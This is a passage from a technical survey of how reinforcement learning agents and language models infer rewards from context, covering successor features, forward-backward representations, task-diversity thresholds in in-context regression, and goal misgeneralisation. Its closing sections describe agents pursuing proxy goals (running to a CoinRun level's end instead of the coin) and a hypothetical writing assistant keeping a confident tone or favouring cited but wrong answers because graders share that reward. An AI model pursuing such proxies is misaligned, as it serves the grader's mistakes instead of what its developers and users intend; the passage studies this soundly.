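Most of these experiments tested agents on tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, with a new goal cell or payout rate. Zintgraf and colleagues expect that outside that distribution, the agent will update its belief incorrectly and its policy won't be able to interpret the unfamiliar belief that results. For example, a writing assistant that has only learned to infer the preferred length may take a low score from a humour grader as a sign that its answer was too long.

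*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much a wrong inference about the task can affect the predicted value of a policy. If the mistake changes the predicted reward by at most ε per step, it adds at most ε/(1 − γ) to the error in the predicted value. With γ = 0.99, a mistake of 0.01 per step can add as much as 1 to that error. The bound for mistakes about the dynamics grows faster as γ approaches 1, in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)².

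Lin and colleagues tested adaptation over a much larger gap between training and test tasks. They used their method, ORBIT, to train the language model Qwen3-8B on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. They then tested it on two new games, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The model plays three episodes of each instance with its weights fixed and the whole transcript in its context. For comparison, they trained another copy of Qwen3-8B on the same five games with a reward for success in single episodes.

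| Success rate in the third episode | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Single-episode training | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| ORBIT | 0.55 | 0.59 |

ORBIT's success rate rose from episode to episode in both games, while the gains from single-episode training levelled off or shrank. This suggests that the model was using its earlier attempts, not just playing better in general. Exploration explains only part of the advantage. After failing the first maze episode, the ORBIT model visited an average of 4.69 new locations in the second, compared with 4.11 for the model trained on single episodes and 1.64 for the original model.

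Larger models gained most in the third episode, and a 14-billion-parameter version matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The scores in the comparison between model sizes are somewhat inflated, because Lin and colleagues chose each model's best checkpoint by its third-episode success on the test games.

The prompts for both test games define success, so the model has to discover a map or a code rather than an objective. In Mastermind, the hidden code determines which guess earns the reward. The code is three different digits from 1 to 6, so there are 120 possible reward functions, and a model that finds the code has inferred which one applies. But the rules describe all of them in advance. These results show that a language model can learn to infer rewards of a known form in a game it has never trained on, but not that it could work out an unstated objective from its scores.

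In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) tested simulated robots on whole families of manipulation tasks absent from training. METTA sends the last action and reward to a memory that is a small model. Gradient steps adjust this memory during the episode, while the rest of the network stays fixed. METTA succeeded more than half the time on the held-out families of the Meta-World benchmark's ML10 and ML45 sets, which have 10 and 45 training families. RL² generalised much less well.

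However, the robots could see their goals in these tests, so they mainly had to identify the task family. When Najar and colleagues switched off the memory's updates, performance on ML10 hardly changed. The updates mattered far more when the goal was hidden. In a task of pushing an object to an unknown position, METTA did much better in the first episode with the updates than without them, and the version without them had still not caught up after 25 episodes. Removing the updates also greatly reduced performance in mazes that give a reward only at the goal.

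METTA's strongest result on unfamiliar task families comes from tasks with visible goals. Its evidence for inferring hidden goals comes from the pushing task and the mazes, where the test goals were new but the kind of task was familiar.

### Agents that see their rewards

RL², VariBAD and METTA all receive their last reward as an input, and Fang and Rajan's exploration records include the reward for every move. In ORBIT, the game's messages, such as Mastermind's feedback on a guess or the announcement that the player has reached the goal, enter the transcript, where the model can use them in its next attempt. The number of successes goes separately to the training algorithm, which uses it to update the weights.

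In reinforcement learning for language models, the reward usually updates the weights but isn't given to the model as input, so the model lacks the evidence that an RL²-style procedure uses. If an assistant doesn't receive its scores, its hidden state after a formal answer is the same whether the grader gave it 1 or 0. It can infer its reward only from other cues, such as the wording of the prompt or the output of a test it runs on its own code.

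## Successor features and agents that take the reward as an input

RL² and similar agents receive their rewards as observations, and training determines how the network uses them. Other agents are built with separate parts. One part learns what each way of behaving leads to, another infers what the current task rewards, and a simple calculation combines the two.

### Separating consequences from rewards

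Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a list of features, φ(s, a, s′). These are numbers that describe what happens when action a takes the agent from state s to state s′. The reward for that step is

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

where w is a list of weights, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. One of their examples is an animal whose desire for food and water depends on how hungry and thirsty it is. The first feature could be 1 on each step in which the animal eats, and the second 1 on each step in which it drinks. As the animal gets thirstier, the features keep their meaning and only w changes.

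The successor features of a policy are the discounted sums of features that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards:

ψ(s, a) = E[φₜ₊₁ + γφₜ₊₂ + γ²φₜ₊₃ + …]

Multiplying by w turns the features into rewards, so the expected return, usually written Q, is

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

The agent can learn ψ with any method that predicts returns, treating each feature as a reward. When the real reward function changes, one multiplication gives the new value of every stored policy.

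Suppose the animal has food and water beside it, with one policy for eating and another for drinking, and let γ = 0.9. Eating on every step gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the eating policy has ψ = (10, 0) and the drinking policy has ψ = (0, 10). With new weights w = (0.3, 0.7), eating is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3 and drinking is worth 7, so the animal drinks. If the weights change to (0.8, 0.2), eating is worth 8 and drinking is worth 2, so the animal eats, while ψ stays the same for both policies.

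Barreto and colleagues call the rule for choosing actions generalised policy improvement. In each state, the agent calculates the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. If the values are exact, the resulting behaviour is at least as good as the best stored policy, and it can be better because different policies may be best in different states. If the water were nine steps away, for example, drinking would be worth only 0.7 × 10 × 0.9⁹, or about 2.71, and the animal should eat.

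The rule can still miss a good option that no stored policy uses. Suppose a place two steps away provides 0.7 of each feature on every step. With w = (0.5, 0.5), eating and drinking are worth 5 each, while walking to that place is worth 0.81 × 7 = 5.67. Neither stored policy goes there, so the animal stays where it is. Barreto and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is small when the new weights are close to weights for which the agent already has an optimal policy. But their bound is loose, allowing a loss of about 14 in this example, where the actual loss is 0.67.

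The first experiment used a four-room environment where an agent collected objects of three classes. The reward for each class changed every 20,000 steps, giving 250 tasks in a row. The successor-feature agent's average return was more than double that of another method that reused old policies, and that method earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. In a second experiment, a simulated arm trained on four target positions also improved on eight others. But its features were the distances to all 12 targets and it received the reward weights w directly, so the designers had given it everything it needed to represent the test rewards.

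### Estimating the weights

When nobody supplies w, the agent can infer it from experience. It records the features and the reward at each step, then finds the weights that minimise the squared prediction error:

Σᵢ (rᵢ − φᵢ · w)²

If the animal earns 0.3 for a bite and 0.7 for a drink, those two observations determine both weights. If it eats and drinks in the same step and earns 1, the weights could be (0.3, 0.7), (0.5, 0.5) or any other pair that adds up to 1. An agent therefore needs varied experience to learn each feature's weight, and more of it when the rewards are noisy.

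The posterior over reward functions is now a belief about a few weights, so an agent that will learn nothing more about the reward can act on their average. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpTI-BFM, a method for agents that can still explore. It tracks which weights are still plausible and acts on an optimistic choice among them.

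Barreto and colleagues also point out that w could be a function of the agent's observations, which would let the agent identify the task before receiving any reward. A writing assistant with this design might read w from its prompt.

### Forward-backward representations

Writing useful features by hand is difficult when nobody knows the future tasks. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced forward-backward representations, which an agent learns from experience without rewards. The agent trains two networks, F(s, a, z) and B(s, a), which each output a vector of d numbers. The product F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′) estimates how often the agent will later take action a′ in state s′ if it starts in state s, takes action a, and then follows policy π_z. The estimate discounts later visits and is relative to how common that state-action pair is in the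 training data.

A new reward function becomes a task vector, z, which is an average over the training data:

z = E[r(s, a) B(s, a)]

The agent then takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. This works because a policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the expected discounted number of visits. Replacing the visits with F · B reduces this sum to F · z. The policy therefore always takes the action with the highest value under its own value function, so it is optimal. Touati and Ollivier prove that perfect training gives an optimal policy for every bounded reward function.

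Training covers many reward functions, although the environment provides no rewards during it. The training software draws random task vectors z and improves the policy π_z for the artificial reward each one represents. This is a form of training with visible rewards, because z is an input to the policy.

Once the agent is trained, a user can describe tasks that nobody specified in advance. To get a policy that reaches one position while avoiding others, Touati and Ollivier took B for the target and subtracted a multiple of B for each forbidden position. Their agents completed such tasks in mazes, with a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pac-Man.

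Real training falls well short of the perfect case. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions. With fewer, the error in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large for some reward functions. Even in an environment with three states, the standard algorithm had not converged after 100,000 updates. They suspect the cause is a circular dependency, since F determines the policy, which in turn determines what F should predict.

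Their simpler version learns the consequences of one fixed policy, the one that collected the data, and then improves on that policy once for each task. Without further training on the test rewards, it scored 24% higher than the standard method on average across ten simulated domains. It scored higher on a four-legged robot (645 against 246) and in a large maze (30 against 25), but lower on a walking robot (379 against 400). On a cube-moving task, it scored 3, compared with 2 for the standard method and 30 for the best method. These agents can pursue rewards they never received in training, but they do very badly on some tasks.

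### Many rewards without a preference among them

Ideally, an agent of this kind has no fixed preference among reward functions. Its networks represent the outcomes of behaviour, and the weights or task vector determine which outcomes it pursues. If a developer reversed the signs of the animal's weights, the same agent would avoid food and water. If all the weights were zero, every action would have the same value.

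The agent can also do well on many reward functions without having the goal of obtaining reward. When it estimates w, it uses past rewards as data for a regression. If a developer supplied the same w directly and switched off the reward signal, the agent would take the same actions.

Practical versions do have some tendencies that are the same for every task. *BFM-Zero* (2025) describes a controller for humanoid robots that accepts a reward function or a motion to imitate. Its training builds on a method that keeps the policies close to recorded human movement. Zheng and colleagues add a term that favours the actions in their training data. Both training methods influence what the agent does under any task vector.

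### Rewards outside the features

Successor features can represent a reward function exactly only if some weighted sum of them equals it. The regression that fits the weights drops any part of the reward that the features cannot predict. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, notes that forward-backward agents have the same limit, because they also project the reward onto a finite set of learned features.

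Suppose a writing assistant has two features. The first is +1 if an answer cites sources and −1 if it doesn't, and the second is +1 if the answer is formal and −1 if it is casual. The grader's reward is

0.3 × citations + 0.7 × formality + 2 × accuracy

where accuracy is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The assistant has no feature for accuracy. If all combinations of the three qualities are equally common in its data, the regression gives weights of 0.3 and 0.7 and treats the accuracy term as noise. More data would not change this. Now suppose the assistant must choose between two answers:

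| Answer | Predicted reward | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cites sources, formal, wrong | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| No sources, formal, correct | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The assistant chooses the wrong answer, and would do so even if the weight on accuracy were 200 or the grader rewarded mistakes. It can still adapt when the weights on citations and formality change, but its features act as a fixed proxy across reward functions that differ only in how they treat accuracy. This proxy comes from what the agent can represent, whereas others can persist because graders share errors.

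Correlations in the data can make the result more misleading. If 75% of the formal answers were correct and 75% of the casual ones were wrong, the regression would attribute part of the reward for accuracy to formality. The weight on formality would rise from 0.7 to 1.7, and the assistant would give formality more weight than the grader does.

An agent can do reasonably well on a reward outside the span if the missing part is small. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that performance guarantees are possible for such tasks. Tu and colleagues bound the loss by the product of the largest error in the reconstructed reward and the difference between the states that the chosen policy and the optimal policy visit. For the two answers above, the bound is 2 × 2 = 4, and the actual loss is 3.4.

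Touati and Ollivier expect their learned features to preserve broad patterns in the reward but blur local details. In a maze, their agent with d = 25 often stopped right next to its goal. Ollivier later found that the same features are best on average for three kinds of random reward, assuming that the policy stays close to a reference policy. When actions have predictable effects and later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones, these features capture variations over long distances. They could still omit a detail that a developer cares about.

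Adding features widens the span but may not improve behaviour. Tu and colleagues trained agents with different numbers of features to reach goals in a maze, then inferred the task vector with ordinary least squares and with their own method, BLS. BLS starts from the least-squares estimate and adjusts it to increase the gap in predicted reward between high-reward and low-reward states.

| Success rate | 25 features | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
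|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 70.9% | 74.3% | 59.2% | 25.3% | 9.2% | 22.0% |
| BLS | 84.7% | 87.7% | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.6% | 82.7% |

BLS changes only the task vector, so with 500 features the trained network could already reach most of the goals, but least squares selected the wrong behaviour. Rewarded states are rare in these tasks, so least squares can get a small total error by fitting the many states without reward. Across nine navigation and manipulation tasks, BLS raised the average success rate of forward-backward agents from 40.8% to 44.8%, and that of a related method, TD-JEPA, from 32.6% to 45.3%. A low score on a new reward can therefore come from poor inference even when the agent has the necessary skill.

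### Policies trained end to end

These agents are designed to separate consequences from rewards, but a policy trained end to end may not learn to do so. Its weights may combine knowledge of what actions lead to with a tendency towards whatever training rewarded, in which case a developer has no w to replace. Language models trained by reinforcement learning normally have no such input either.

Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two approaches on a simulated walking robot. They trained agents on 10,000 variations of its body and surroundings, always with the same reward for walking. At test time, they introduced rewards for walking backwards, crouching and walking in a crouch, which the end-to-end agent failed to follow. A hybrid agent that could infer a task vector kept improving well beyond the two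 episodes per task it had in training. But on the original walking reward, inferring the task vector worked noticeably worse than the end-to-end approach.

The end-to-end agent's reward function never changed during training, so it didn't have to learn to infer the reward. We therefore can't conclude from its failure how it would behave after training on many reward functions. Grigsby and colleagues varied the number of reward functions in a simpler grid environment, where the agent had to find the most rewarding cell. The end-to-end agent generalised better as the training rewards and grid layouts became more diverse, and it needed variety in both.

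The agents with successor features could handle new rewards in a single grid without reward labels in training, but they failed when training included several layouts. Adding a network that infers the layout restored much of their ability to adapt. Even the hybrid agent failed on five unfamiliar robot manipulation tasks, whether or not it inferred a task vector. Separating the reward from the rest of the agent makes the agent's goal easier to change, but the agent still has to know how to achieve the new goal.

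## How many reward functions it takes

In Grigsby and colleagues' grid environment, the end-to-end agent did better on new rewards as its training became more diverse. In-context linear regression, a supervised problem, makes it easier to study how much diversity is enough, because the best way to use a list of known tasks and the best way to handle any task both have exact formulas.

The problem is close to inferring a reward. Suppose a grader scores an answer as

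y = w · x + ε

where x lists the answer's features, such as its length and formality, w lists the grader's weights, and ε is random noise. The prompt shows several answers with their scores, and the model has to predict the score of one more. An agent with successor features solves the same regression to find its reward weights, but its designers built the regression in. A transformer has to learn how to do it.

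### Two estimates from the same scores

Suppose training uses M graders with weights w₁ to w_M, all equally common. The prediction with the lowest average error on these graders uses

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the noise variance and pᵢ is the posterior probability of grader i given the scores in the prompt. Researchers call this exact form of the memorising strategy the discrete minimum mean squared error (dMMSE) estimator.

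If every prompt instead comes from a new grader, whose weights follow a standard normal distribution, the best estimate is ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X has one row of features for each scored answer, y lists the scores, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression is least squares with a pull towards zero that weakens as evidence accumulates. It is the generalising strategy because its prior covers every possible w.

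An example with one feature is enough to show the difference. Let x = 1 for every answer and σ² = 0.25, and suppose training included only two graders, with weights 1 and −1. The table gives each strategy's estimate of w for a known grader whose scores are all 1, and for a new grader whose scores are all 0.3.

| Scored answers in the prompt | Known grader, w = 1: memorising | Known grader: generalising | New grader, w = 0.3: memorising | New grader: generalising |
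|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.800 | 0.834 | 0.240 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.941 | 1.000 | 0.282 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.295 |

The memorising strategy needs only one score to identify the known grader. With the new grader, more scores make its estimate worse, because they only increase its confidence in the nearer of the two graders on its list.

Both strategies use the context, so a model that improves during an episode may still be choosing from a list. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022) calls it task identification when a model improves with more examples only on tasks very similar to its training tasks. A general-purpose learner also improves on significantly different tasks.

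### The threshold in linear regression

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on this problem with 8 dimensions, up to 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25. They drew M weight vectors once and generated new inputs and noise for every training sequence, so only the tasks repeated.

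With up to about 2⁶ = 64 training tasks, the transformer's error closely matched that of dMMSE, which is optimal on the training tasks and poor on new ones. With more training tasks, the transformer's predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. It then did much better than dMMSE on new tasks but was no longer optimal on the training tasks.

This is surprising because the training objective favours dMMSE for any finite list of tasks. More training should therefore bring the transformer closer to dMMSE, and it did when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ (16,384 and 32,768). Above the threshold, training on more sequences per task brought the transformer closer to ridge regression. The threshold was the same whether the researchers increased the batch size or the number of training steps.

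A transformer that couldn't store thousands of tasks precisely might be using an approximate list of them. To test this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each task on dMMSE's list with a small cloud of similar tasks and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this estimator.

Weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training, lowered the threshold but also worsened performance. A small transformer had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and adding layers or widening the model raised it. Widening the larger transformer had no effect on the threshold. A model with more room to store a list of tasks may therefore need more tasks before it generalises, at least up to some size.

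### Tasks per dimension

The threshold also rose with the number of dimensions, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks in 8 dimensions to 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32, or about 2,000 tasks per dimension. A list that covered the space of possible tasks would have to grow much faster, because the volume of that space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, analysed a much simpler model, a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear steps. They measured generalisation as the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. Let κ be the number of training tasks divided by the number of dimensions. In the limit of many dimensions, long contexts and plentiful training data, this gap is proportional to 1 − κ when κ is below 1, and zero when κ is above 1.

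Four tasks in eight dimensions can span at most four of the dimensions, so training includes no tasks that vary in the other four. Once there are as many tasks as dimensions, they can span the whole space. With shorter contexts and less data, the gap shrinks gradually, in proportion to 1/κ for large κ. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations agree with the results.

The simple model's threshold of one task per dimension is about 2,000 times lower than the transformer's, probably in part because the simple model can store fewer tasks. In eight dimensions, it has 72 adjustable numbers, enough to store at most nine tasks, while an eight-layer transformer can store a long list. The two thresholds also measure different things, since Lu and colleagues found where the gap between new and old tasks disappears, while Raventós and colleagues found where extra training stops pushing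 the model towards using the list.

For graders, the corresponding dimension is the number of independent ways their preferences can differ. If it were 100, the simple model's ratio would imply 100 graders and the transformer's about 200,000. Nobody knows the dimension for graders of real text, and their scores may not be linear in any convenient features. For example, a grader that prefers medium length penalises both very short and very long answers.

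*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) studied nonlinear scores with two simple attention models. A model that applies fixed nonlinear features before attention needs on the order of dᵏ examples in the prompt to learn a component of degree k, where d is the number of dimensions. A model that learns its nonlinear step after attention needs only on the order of d examples. The evidence needed for inference therefore depends on the architecture as well as on the graders.

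### Loss against complexity

A finite list of training tasks always has a best predictor, so it needs explaining that a network would learn anything else. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They trained transformers on linear regression, on classification, and on predicting draws from urns with unknown mixtures of balls. In all three settings, the transformers' predictions were close to a weighted average of a memorising predictor and a generalising one. The log odds in favour of the memorising predictor were

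η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − C

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and C is the penalty for its extra complexity. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. A positive η favours memorising.

Ridge regression is the same short calculation for any number of tasks, while dMMSE needs a list of the tasks, which grows with each one added. Early in training, N is small, so the complexity penalty dominates and the network generalises. As N grows, dMMSE's advantage in loss, ΔL, matters more. Adding tasks raises C and lowers ΔL, because a long enough list becomes hard to distinguish from the full range of tasks.

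The formula predicted the transformers' outputs closely with only three fitted constants. Its mean R² in linear regression was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit. Wider networks had a smaller complexity penalty and memorised more, consistent with the effect of capacity on Raventós and colleagues' small transformers.

The formula also gives the point in training at which the two predictors have equal weight:

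N* = (C / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, this point would come four times later when C/ΔL doubled. In the urn experiments, N* grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

### Generalisation that fades

A network can therefore learn to generalise and later lose the ability. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reported this effect, called transience, in transformers that had learned to label items from examples in their context. With longer training, they gradually came to rely on labels stored in their weights instead, while the training loss kept falling. This happened even though the examples in the context were enough to solve every training problem. An earlier study of the same setting had stopped training after 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked, so the ability could have looked permanent.

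Other experiments also show generalisation giving way to memorisation. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) attributes this to an algorithm that does better on the training set, though it may be more complex, slowly displacing the one that generalises. *Learning to grok* (2024), on arithmetic with remainders, found memorisation with few tasks and generalisation with many. With 2⁸ tasks, memorisation was weak at first but eventually dominated. For linear regression, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) explains that ridge regression comes first because it is simpler, and dMMSE comes later because it is more accurate on the training tasks.

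In Raventós and colleagues' small transformers, the training step at which the network came closest to ridge regression was proportional to M^0.47, for M up to 2¹⁰ tasks. Quadrupling the number of tasks therefore nearly doubled the time before the network turned back towards dMMSE. Wurgaft and colleagues found much faster growth for N*, but N* marks the halfway point of the change, and their experiments used urns.

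Researchers disagree about whether the ability always fades eventually when the number of tasks is finite. Raventós and colleagues trained their small transformers for up to 2 million steps, and those with enough tasks kept moving closer to ridge regression. They concluded that the networks were not merely undertrained. Wurgaft and colleagues, however, found that networks slowly drifted towards memorising even with many tasks. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) also describes transience as underfitting. In its theory, a network heading for the memorising solution first learns a simplified version of it, which is approximately the generalising solution.

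*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesises a true threshold of about 7,000 tasks, above which the model never memorises. The time its transformers took to memorise K tasks grew roughly in proportion to 1/(7,000 − K)², so going from 3,500 to 6,000 tasks would make memorising take about 12 times longer. By contrast, *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a period of generalisation that lengthens with task diversity but still ends. No finite experiment can fully distinguish a very slow change from no change. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula allows both outcomes, since N* becomes infinite if the two predictors have the same loss.

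Suppose developers train the writing assistant on 20 graders for a very long time, with new prompts throughout. Each prompt includes a few scored sample answers. Early on, the assistant might learn a general way to infer a grader's preferences from the samples, and its answers for a twenty-first grader would improve. Later, it might learn to recognise each of the 20 graders from a single sample and apply a style it has memorised for that grader. Its training score would keep rising, but its answers for the twenty-first grader would get worse.

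The developers would notice the change only if they kept some graders out of training and tested the assistant with them throughout the run. Writing more prompts for the same 20 graders might not help. In Raventós and colleagues' experiments, when the number of tasks was below the threshold, training on more data from the same tasks worsened performance on new ones.

### Many similar tasks

An agent may learn less from a thousand graders that differ only slightly than from a hundred that differ widely. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured diversity by how much of a sphere of possible tasks the training tasks were drawn from, rather than by the number of tasks. They trained transformers on one part of the sphere and tested them on another. As the training part grew, the transformers switched from a solution that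 worked only within the training distribution to one that worked on the whole sphere.

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines diversity by the low-dimensional subspaces that contain the tasks. With enough diversity, a model can generalise to tasks that had zero probability in training. It also speeds up learning, because the model first learns what the tasks have in common and can then learn their differences faster.

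Adding tasks can even do harm. In Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues' *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), the training tasks vary strongly in some directions and weakly in others. More training tasks reduce the error when the test tasks vary in much the same way, but can increase it when they don't. Suppose a developer's graders differ greatly in how much they reward formality and hardly at all in how much they reward citations. Each new grader of this kind gives the assistant more reason to ignore citations, which would be a mistake with a grader that rewards only citations.

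Training on many tasks of one kind also doesn't prepare a model for another kind. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024) trained models on up to about 2²⁰ linear regression tasks, far more than Raventós and colleagues' threshold, and tested them on quadratic functions and small neural networks. None generalised to these functions.

### Policies that have to explore

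These models receive their evidence in the prompt and are trained on the correct answer. But a policy has to choose what to try, and its reward depends only on what it did. Memorising the training reward functions could therefore limit the evidence it collects. If the assistant knows only a formal and a casual grader, it can tell them apart with one formal answer. It has no reason to test whether citations matter, so it might never discover that a new grader rewards them.

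The pressure to memorise may also differ between regression and reinforcement learning. In regression, even a small error in the estimated weights adds to the loss, whereas in reinforcement learning a more accurate belief about the reward increases the return only if it changes the agent's actions. If Wurgaft and colleagues' trade-off carries over, generalisation could last longer where greater accuracy wouldn't change those actions, but their experiments didn't test this.

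Few reinforcement learning studies vary the number of training tasks on a large scale. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, did so with AdA, a transformer agent that acts in simulated 3D worlds. A task combines a world, meaning the terrain and objects, with a game, which specifies the goal and the rules for what happens when objects interact. The researchers compared two pools of training tasks:

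| | Worlds | Games | Possible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pool | 4,000 | 50,000 | 200 million |
| Large pool | 50,000 | 500,000 | 25 billion |

Agents of the same size scored higher on held-out tasks when trained on the larger pool, and the improvement was especially clear at the 20th percentile of scores. The larger of two transformers also gained more from the larger pool, which Bauer and colleagues take as a sign that large models are especially prone to overfitting a small pool. This fits the regression results on capacity. Larger models still did better on held-out tasks overall.

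Comparing two pool sizes isn't enough to locate a threshold, and even the smaller pool is far larger than those in the regression experiments. The number of worlds and the number of games also increased together, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from more varied goals. Much of what AdA discovers through exploration is also about the rules of its world, which are part of the dynamics, not the reward.

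Training on many tasks doesn't guarantee success. *XLand-100B* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2024) contains complete learning histories for nearly 30,000 tasks in a simpler grid version of such worlds, with 2.5 billion episodes in all. Common methods for in-context reinforcement learning still struggled with new and diverse tasks. For eight-dimensional regression, 30,000 tasks would be near the top of the range where Raventós and colleagues placed their threshold, but there is no reason to expect the same range in grid worlds.

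Other studies vary the surroundings and keep the reward the same. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained agents on different numbers of levels of the video game CoinRun, up to 10,000, and tested them on 20 new ones. The colours and layouts change from level to level, but the agent always has to avoid obstacles and reach a golden coin, so it could do well on every new level with "reach the coin" as a fixed goal. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) uses "task generalisation" only for cases where the dynamics stay the same and the reward function changes. It relates the difficulty of generalising to the number of training environments and how much they vary.

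The amount of evidence in each episode matters too. *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) trained models to predict the dynamics of cart-pole and navigation environments, and found that in-context learning needed both diverse environments and a long enough context. It leaves rewards and policies to later work.

Even counting reward functions is difficult. Lin and colleagues define a task by its dynamics and reward function, so each secret word in Wordle is a separate task, and one game can supply thousands of reward functions of the same form. Humplik and colleagues needed only about 100 training tasks, but the rewards in their invisible-target problem, for example, differed only in the target's position. Of these reinforcement learning experiments, Grigsby and colleagues' grid comes closest to separating the effects of varied rewards and varied surroundings.

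## Fixed proxies that survive because the rewards share something

The number of reward functions also doesn't measure how much they have in common. If a thousand graders disagree about length and formality but all reward a confident tone, training on all of them gives an assistant no reason to write less confidently.

### A shared part and an individual part

Let grader i's reward for an answer x be

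rᵢ(x) = c(x) + uᵢ(x)

where c is the part that all the graders share and uᵢ is the part that belongs to grader i alone. Suppose m graders are equally common. Each gives 0.8 for a confident tone and 0.2 for its own favourite style, which no other grader favours. An assistant that always writes confidently in one of these styles earns an average of 0.8 + 0.2/m. If the graders shared nothing and gave 1 for their favourite style, keeping to one style would earn only 1/m.

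| Number of graders | Fixed policy, nothing shared | Fixed policy, shared part worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.8002 |

When the graders share nothing, each extra one makes a fixed style less rewarding and inferring the reward more useful. When every grader gives 0.8 for a confident tone, a policy that always uses that tone earns at least 0.8, and identifying the grader adds less than 0.2. Dropping the tone would lose 0.8 under every grader, so adding more graders of this kind doesn't weaken the habit.

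Training reinforces whatever the reward functions share, whether that is something the developers want, such as correctness, or a mistake that all the graders make.

Now suppose nine graders in ten add 0.8 for a confident tone and the tenth subtracts 0.8. If the agent has no cue about which grader is scoring it, a confident tone still adds an average of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.64. The best policy therefore keeps the confident tone, even if the agent's features could represent every grader's reward.

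### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a game in which a coin is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels that start at the left and always have the coin at the right end, next to a wall.

When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one training rewarded.

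The reward function never changed here, but the levels play the same role as the graders. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right end" earn the same reward on every training level, so adding more levels of the same kind can't help the agent tell them apart. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the game, trained an agent on 100,000 levels and found the same behaviour. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline that cycled at random through three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%, because an agent heading right often runs into the coin by accident.

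Langosco and colleagues trained maze agents that learned other proxies. One agent, trained with cheese always in the upper right corner, still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it took the gem 89% of the time. Its training reward was consistent with pursuing either colour or shape, so the network's own biases must have determined the choice.

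A single training run can produce two proxies. The algorithm used in CoinRun trains a policy alongside a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall. Yet when the researchers made the wall permeable, the policy went through it in all 114 episodes where it reached the wall.

### Training cases that separate the proxy from the goal

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent's behaviour, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and their agent then found coins anywhere. The maze agent needed more variety. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a proxy until that region was quite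 large.

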